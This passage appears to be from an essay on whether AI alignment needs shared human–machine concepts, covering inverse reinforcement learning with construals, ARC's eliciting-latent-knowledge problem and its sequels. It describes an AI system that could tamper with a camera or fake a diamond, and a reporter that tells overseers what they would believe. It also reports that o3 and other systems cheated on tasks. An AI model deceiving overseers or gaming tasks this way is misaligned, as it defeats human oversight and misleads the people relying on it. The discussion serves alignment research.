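The 2023 paper makes this argument precise using inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring a person's goals from her actions. The observer sees a series of actions $\zeta$ and considers possible reward functions $R$, each of which scores the things she might do. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(R \mid \zeta) \propto P(R) \prod_t \pi_{(R,T)}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $T$ describes what each action leads to, and $\pi_{(R,T)}(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that someone who wants $R$ and plans with $T$ takes action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. The standard method assumes that people plan with the true $T$. Rane and colleagues allow for a construal $\tilde{T}$, a simplified version of the situation that the person has in mind, and infer it together with the reward:

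$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(R, \tilde{T}) \prod_t \pi_{(R,\tilde{T})}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

In an example from Rane and colleagues, Alice wants coffee and can go to a bakery or a fast-food restaurant. She prefers the bakery, but it is in a closed courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she doesn't know the building is unlocked, she will go to the restaurant. Rane and colleagues turned this into three simulated mazes. Only one maze has a route to the bakery that doesn't go through an unlocked building, so Alice goes to the bakery in that maze and to the restaurant in the other two.

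Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how the two methods differ. Suppose Alice picks her favourite place 90 percent of the time when she thinks she can reach both, and when she thinks she can reach only one, she goes there.

| Alice prefers | She knows about the unlocked buildings | Probability of her three choices |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Restaurant | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
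| Bakery | No | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Restaurant | No | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

The standard method uses only the first two rows and gives a 90 percent probability that Alice prefers the restaurant. If all four rows start out equally likely, the joint method gives an 83 percent probability that she prefers the bakery. It would still favour the bakery if the observer had initially given her only a 9 percent chance of not knowing about the buildings. In the simulations, too, the joint method gave the right answer, while the standard method assigned a high probability to the wrong one.

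The joint method depends on the maze where Alice can reach the bakery without the shortcut. Without that maze, the probability that she prefers the bakery falls to 36 percent, because if Alice doesn't know about the buildings, she goes to the restaurant whichever place she prefers. In that case, modelling her construal makes the observer less confident but can't show which place she prefers.

Rane and colleagues also cite an upper limit on how much an observer can lose by ignoring construals:

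$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, d$$

Here $\gamma$ is the share of its value that a reward keeps with each step of delay, $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward, and $d$ is the largest difference between $T$ and $\tilde{T}$ for any one action. The paper takes this upper limit to show that the risk grows quickly as these quantities increase. The simulations are better evidence, because an upper limit doesn't show that any loss occurs, and this one can be very loose. If Alice is certain that a door won't open and it always does, $d$ is 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is 180, although no two ways of acting can differ by more than 20 in total discounted reward.

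### What people infer

Rane and colleagues tested whether people take construals into account by showing 100 participants replays of simulated walks. Participants said whether each walker had realised she could use the shortcuts and which goal she preferred. At least 98 percent identified the preferred goal in three of the four cases. In the hard case, where the walker preferred a goal she usually thought she couldn't reach, 70 percent did.

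Across the four cases, people's answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint method and 0.757 with the standard one. Four cases are too few to establish that these correlations differ. The hard case is more informative because most people got it right and the standard method got it wrong. However, the instructions told participants that a goal might seem inaccessible to someone who wasn't paying attention to the shortcuts. The experiment therefore shows that people can use this possibility when someone points it out, but not that they would think of it themselves.

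It's also doubtful that Alice's problem is conceptual. She knows what an unlocked door is, but doesn't know that this one is unlocked. The joint method chose from a short list of possible construals that the researchers had supplied, and they accept that a hard-coded list would be inadequate in real settings with countless features. If a person and a machine had concepts as different as Cappelen and Dever imagine, the right construal might not be on the machine's list.

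The successful observer doesn't share Alice's construal either. It knows about the unlocked buildings, and infers her preference because it can represent how the city looks to someone who doesn't know about them. Griffiths does much the same when he works out what his toddlers want. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a machine must be able to model people's concepts, even if it plans with different ones. This is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title.

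### The diamond in the vault

The difficulty also arises in the other direction, when a machine has information that people want expressed in their own terms. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The system predicts what the camera will show under each possible plan and chooses the plan whose predicted video looks best to people. Some plans keep the diamond safe, while others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly in those cases, the system must in some sense have registered the tampering.

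People could try to train an added part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using cases simple enough that they know the answer. Two very different reporters would do perfectly well in training. The direct translator finds the answer in the system's own model of the world. If that model records what is at every position in space, for example, the translator checks which position holds the diamond. The human simulator works out what a person who watched the video would believe. Both say "yes" when the diamond is plainly safe and "no" when it is plainly gone, but if the diamond is gone and the video is faked well enough, the simulator still says "yes".

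Everyone understands what it means for a diamond to leave a room, so this problem arises even when people have a good concept. Christiano and colleagues expected the translator to be hard to find when the machine has a different ontology, meaning the things and properties it uses to model the world. It might model the world as atoms, or predict society from principles that don't involve individual people's beliefs. They worried most about messy differences that have no short description. But they said that language models might mostly use human concepts, and were unsure whether differences in ontology made up 50 percent of the remaining problem or only 5 percent.

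They looked for a penalty that would make training favour the translator. One of their failed attempts, a penalty on computation, shows how a gap in computation could matter. Suppose it takes $10^{11}$ steps to simulate a person's reasoning, and that translation requires checking a tenth of the variables in the machine's model. With a billion variables, the translator needs only $10^8$ steps, so the penalty favours it. With $10^{13}$ variables, it needs $10^{12}$ steps, so the penalty favours the simulator. This happens because translation takes more steps as the machine's model grows, while the number needed to simulate a person stays fixed.

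The translator may still win if it can reuse work the machine has already done, and Christiano and colleagues left this open. They are also deliberately pessimistic, rejecting a training strategy if it fails for any plausible kind of predictor. The counterexamples show that such failures could happen, but not that they are likely.

### What researchers have tried since

One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares pairs of worlds that look identical on camera, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also distinguish the worlds by something irrelevant, such as a thief's glove behind the camera.

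Other researchers have tried to read the truth from a model's internal activity. In 2022, Burns and colleagues used unlabeled data to find patterns in this activity that carry information about truth, according to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026). In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested methods that need no labels and methods that train on easy questions. The tests used data in which another feature stood out more than truth, unbalanced training sets, and data that included questions to which the model couldn't give a well-defined answer. No method performed reliably on any of these tests.

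*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a related failure in probes like the one that read the Othello board. If researchers train a probe only on cases where the model complies with its instructions, the probe can't distinguish the truth from the answer the instructions prescribe. It may fail on other cases, even though a different probe could still recover the truth from the same activity.

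*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model under evaluators of different quality and telling it which kind is evaluating it. Users then ask it to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. This relies on the model extrapolating from the evaluators it was trained with to one that knows the truth. It could instead learn to answer as it would for a more careful person who would still be fooled by a perfect fake.

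*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee an honest system, meaning one that gives the answer it considers most probable. In its example, a system learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. If the engineer mislabels 10 of 1,000 programs in a predictable way, a system that predicts her labels matches all 1,000, while one that reports the truth matches only 990. If her labels are perfect, both systems match all 1,000, and training may produce either. The two would still disagree about code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

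The theorem covers training strategies that have no preference among systems that perform equally well. It doesn't show how often training would produce the wrong one, and it doesn't rule out methods that look inside the system. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the system describe the world with the same variables. Honesty can therefore fail even when people and the system share all the relevant concepts. Without that assumption, it's unclear what an honest answer would be when a question is about something with no counterpart in the system's model.

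In later work, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tries to avoid some of the need for translation. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* aims to distinguish cases where the model predicts that the diamond will really stay from those where it predicts that someone will make it appear to stay. The method would flag predictions that arise for unusual reasons, which people could do without translating all of the machine's concepts. In *returning to arc*, Christiano describes the current plan as finding explanations of how networks produce their behaviour and using them to predict how the networks will behave in new conditions. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete.

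### Can we do without shared meaning?

On one view, alignment requires much less than shared meaning. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a conception in which an AI system is aligned if it reliably carries out the tasks people give it. A delivery robot whose maps people couldn't understand would be aligned as long as it delivered the parcels. This conception works when people can check the result. When they can't, they need some other reason to think the robot's standard for a completed task is close to theirs. A good score isn't enough, because some systems cheat on software tasks.

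People also cooperate without having identical concepts. Rane and colleagues (2024) accept that two people can talk about apples even if one thinks of them as red and sweet and the other as green and tart. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (Takahashi, 2026) makes this kind of cooperation a goal for AI systems and describes alignment as "processability, not agreement". Each side should be able to use what the other has worked out, even if they represent the world differently. Takahashi adds that such differences can be useful because each side may notice errors the other misses.

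This is a good reason not to demand identical concepts, but what works among people may not work with machines. People vary in what they mean by common words, but they have similar bodies and many similar experiences. Rane and colleagues therefore want stronger evidence of shared concepts from a machine than we would ask of another person. The strength of this argument depends on why human and machine concepts agree, which is the question raised by the convergent abstraction hypothesis.

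Mismatches might also matter less if people could correct them. Rane and colleagues point out that people refine shared concepts through conversation, and some AI systems have learned to ask for missing information. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) tested assistants on 78 requests with a total of 667 hidden details. A simulated user answered their questions but rarely volunteered anything, and an audit found that the assistants got most of the details they recovered by asking. But the user was a program whose description already contained the details. Although the experiment is good evidence that questions can fill gaps in a request, it is much weaker evidence that they can repair a difference in concepts.

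Someone also has to notice a mismatch before they can correct it. If a household robot puts tomatoes with the fruit, its owner can tell it where she wants them. But the owner of the diamond has no reason to correct a system that shows her a perfect fake. Some errors are impossible to undo by the time anyone finds them.

Human text gives a language model much more information about human concepts than Alice's observer has, but that may not solve the problem. A model that predicts people's judgements does what the human simulator does, so it will be wrong wherever people are wrong, as with the robot hand that only seems to grasp the ball.

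*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proposal called cognitive alignment, under which a system should predict a person's choice and also weigh the factors in it as that person would. This could help when the person has never faced a similar choice. It wouldn't help with the diamond, because a system that reasoned exactly like someone watching the video would be fooled by the same fake.

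### When a machine searches for the best plan

Close agreement in ordinary cases can also become unreliable when a machine optimises. Suppose a machine's concept of "safe" agrees with ours on 999 plans out of 1,000, and the remaining plan is one that it wrongly calls safe. If it picks a plan at random, the chance of a bad one is 0.1 percent. If it considers 10,000 plans and the wrongly classified ones score highest, it will choose a bad plan whenever the list contains at least one, which has a probability of

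$$1 - 0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.99995.$$

The concept is the same in both cases, and only the amount of search has changed. The machine would score 99.9 percent on a test of randomly chosen plans, but we would learn almost nothing about this risk from that score.

The result assumes that wrongly classified plans score highest. If they scored no better than other plans, the machine would still choose a bad one only once in 1,000 attempts. The assumption is plausible for the diamond, because it may be easier to fake a reassuring video than to stop every thief. It's less plausible for a machine that sorts fruit, because calling a pear an apple doesn't make the pear easier to sort. More search therefore makes a mismatch dangerous when the machine can score higher by its own standard in the cases where that standard differs from ours.

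### Asimov's First Law

Cappelen and Dever connect alien content with existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. Their example is the First Law from Isaac Asimov's fiction, which forbids robots to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. We can't tell a system to follow this law if it has no concept of injury or harm. They conclude that we have to settle whether a system's content is alien before we can even think about alignment.

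Alignment doesn't always need shared meaning. An engineer can limit the force of a robot arm so that it can't break a bone, whether or not the robot has a concept of injury. People also train dogs not to bite without first settling what concepts dogs have. But these methods work best for dangers that someone has foreseen. A general instruction to avoid harm should also cover new dangers, and for those it matters much more what the machine's concept of harm includes.

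Cappelen and Dever don't think alien content would force us to abandon the First Law. We could look for a concept in the machine that might stand in for harm, and check whether facts about human flourishing determine its content. We could also ask what we use the distinction between flourishing and non-flourishing lives for, and whether the machine's concept could serve the same purpose.

Suppose a hospital's AI system developed one internal state to track whether patients recover and another to track insurance costs. Both might be active for nearly the same patients, but only the first represents what it does because of something that matters to human flourishing. The first would be the better proxy for harm, and the two would be active for different patients if insurers stopped paying for some serious illness.

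This proposal gives researchers something to look for besides a match on past cases. But a concept can have the right origin and still leave things out. A system that learned the concept of harm from medical records might not count humiliation or loss of freedom. People could still use its concept to discuss most injuries. If they used the concept as a law, though, a system that searched hard for ways to reach some other goal might choose plans that cause the harms the concept leaves out.

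Even a perfect match between human and AI meanings would not make a system obey. For example, o3 cheated even though it could recognise that a cheating plan went against the user's intention.

These views predict different results in experiments that compare people and machines on unfamiliar cases.

| Position | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Concept alignment must come first (Rane and colleagues) | Systems that ignore people's construals keep inferring the wrong goals, even from a lot of behaviour | Such systems infer goals equally well in unfamiliar situations |
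| Different representations are fine if each side can use the other's (Takahashi) | Systems with unusual representations can follow instructions in new cases as well as systems with human-like ones | Instruction-following in new cases gets steadily worse as representations become less human-like |
| Correction in use is enough | Feedback on visible mistakes also reduces mistakes that people can't see | Corrected systems keep making the same mistakes where nobody can check |
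| Human text already supplies the concepts | Internal states that track human concepts remain accurate when people are mistaken | Those states follow what people would say instead of the truth |
| Translation from the machine's ontology is a central difficulty (Christiano and colleagues) | Reporters trained on easy questions can repeat what people would believe on hard ones | Ordinary training reliably produces reporters that reveal hidden facts, even in much stronger systems |
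| Alien content affects safety (Cappelen and Dever) | Some states that guide a machine's decisions match no human concept, so safety rules need stand-ins | People find descriptions of those states that pick out the same things in new cases |
| Motives are the main problem | Systems break rules that they can explain and apply correctly | Clearer instructions are enough to stop the violations |
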